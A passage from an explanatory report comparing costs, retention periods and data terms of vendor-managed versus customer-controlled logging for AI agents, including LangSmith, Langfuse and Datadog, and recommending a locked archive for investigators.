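| LangSmith Plus, one user | $2,240 | 180 days |
| Datadog Pro | $11,375 | 90 days |

Many of these prices come from comparison pages by Langfuse, which competes with the other two. Datadog confirms its starting price of $160, and LangChain's *Pricing* confirms the per-user fee and retention periods for LangSmith, its tracing service.

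The ranking depends heavily on how the agents work. LangSmith charges for each run, while Langfuse's *Billable Units* counts every run, step and score. With 10 events per run instead of 100, LangSmith would cost about $22,500 a month and Langfuse about $2,400. Datadog charges only for model calls and would cost $5,375 with its standard 15 days of storage.

Staff will probably cost more than the archive and the checkpoints combined. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, one day a week on this system costs $40,000 a year. The archive costs about $4,300 a year once it holds a full year of data.

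### Vendor or customer control in practice

| | Vendor-managed logging | Customer-controlled logging |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | An account and some instrumentation | A collector, storage, permissions, alerts and usually a database |
| Search | A dashboard built for agent runs | Similar if the firm runs a tracing product, slow if it has only files in a bucket |
| Speed in an incident | Fast for what the dashboard shows; other evidence requires the vendor's help | Depends on who is on call, but nobody has to ask for access |
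| Skills | Reading traces | Running databases and cloud permissions as well |
| Lock-in | Old traces often stay with the vendor | The firm keeps them, but still depends on a file format and a cloud company |
| If the vendor fails | The firm keeps only what it exported | The archive survives, but new records stop if the vendor hosted the agent |

A service can change its terms while a firm is using it. Since September 14, 2026, LangSmith's hosted service has kept new traces for at most 180 days, even for its largest customers, according to LangChain. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a firm relying on this service would fall a few days short of the six-month minimum the EU AI Act sets for logs of high-risk systems. Langfuse reports that LangSmith accounts opened after August 3 need the most expensive plan to export data in bulk.

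According to Langfuse's comparison, from December 1, 2026, LangChain may train AI models on the traces of customers on its standard plans unless they opt out. But in early December, LangChain's pricing page still said that it doesn't train on customers' data. A firm whose traces contain salaries should have its contract state whether LangChain may train on them.

Langfuse's software is free to self-host, but Langfuse's *Pricing* lists audit logs and retention policies only under the paid version. According to Langfuse's *Data Retention*, automatic deletion requires permission to delete files in every bucket the software uses. The firm should therefore give Langfuse a separate working bucket and no access to the locked archive.

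A firm can use a collector to send the same events to a vendor's dashboard for engineers and to a locked archive for investigators. It can then change dashboards without losing evidence, and keep traces in the vendor's expensive service for only a few weeks.

A small company whose agent drafts documents for its own staff can reasonably leave logging to the vendor, but it should still download the log daily to an account the agent's administrator can't change. This needs little more than a scheduled job, and the copy protects the company if the vendor closes or shortens its retention period.

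Customer-controlled storage suits organisations that already have a security team and handle sensitive data, such as hospitals, banks and larger employers. Government bodies that can't send data to outside servers may have no alternative. But a firm without people to maintain the collector and respond to alerts could end up with a worse record than its vendor would have kept.

Witnesses are most useful to firms that expect to show their logs to someone who distrusts them, such as a regulator or a business partner. The complete design is worth the work when an agent can move money, change production systems or send confidential data outside the firm. A firm that can't build all of it should start with the gateway and the locked archive, then add witnesses when it needs to convince an outsider.
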